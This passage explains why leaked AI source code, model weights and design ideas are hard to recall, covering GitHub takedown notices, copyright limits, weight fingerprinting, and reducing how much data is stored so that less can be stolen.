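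If GitHub had removed 99% of the roughly 41,000 copies its users made, about 410 would have remained, and anyone who wants to read the code needs only one. A takedown notice to GitHub also doesn't affect copies on laptops or other sites. An owner can ask GitHub to remove a whole family of forks instead of listing each one, which is faster but can take down repositories that contain nothing stolen. GitHub publishes the notices it receives, so the request draws attention to what the owner wants to hide.

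Copyright protects the text of a program but not its methods, which made the Python version that appeared after the leak harder to deal with. A line-by-line translation may still infringe, but a new program that coordinates its agents the same way generally doesn't, and coding agents have made such rewriting easy.

Takedown requests still make the code harder for a casual visitor to find and warn established companies not to build products on it. They may also help the owner argue that it never gave up its claim to confidentiality. But they can't stop a rival's engineer who has already read the code from using that knowledge.

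Model weights are even harder to recall. People shared the leaked LLaMA weights over BitTorrent, a system in which each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so no single host could remove them. A copied model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer can't switch it off. A developer can hide a fingerprint in the weights, such as an odd answer to a particular question, and use it later to show that a rival's product contains the stolen model. This helps in a lawsuit against a company that can be identified, but does little against an anonymous group.

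When ideas leak, there isn't even a file to look for. OpenAI could repair its messaging system after the 2023 intrusion, but it could only wait for the leaked design details to go out of date.

The most helpful work on such material happens before a leak, and much of it is storing less. A company that saves 10,000 customer prompts a day and keeps them for a year has 3.65 million that an intruder could take. If it deletes them after 14 days, it has 140,000, about 4% as many. A developer has to keep the training recipe it is using, but it can delete last year's checkpoints, old experiment logs and test samples from finished projects.
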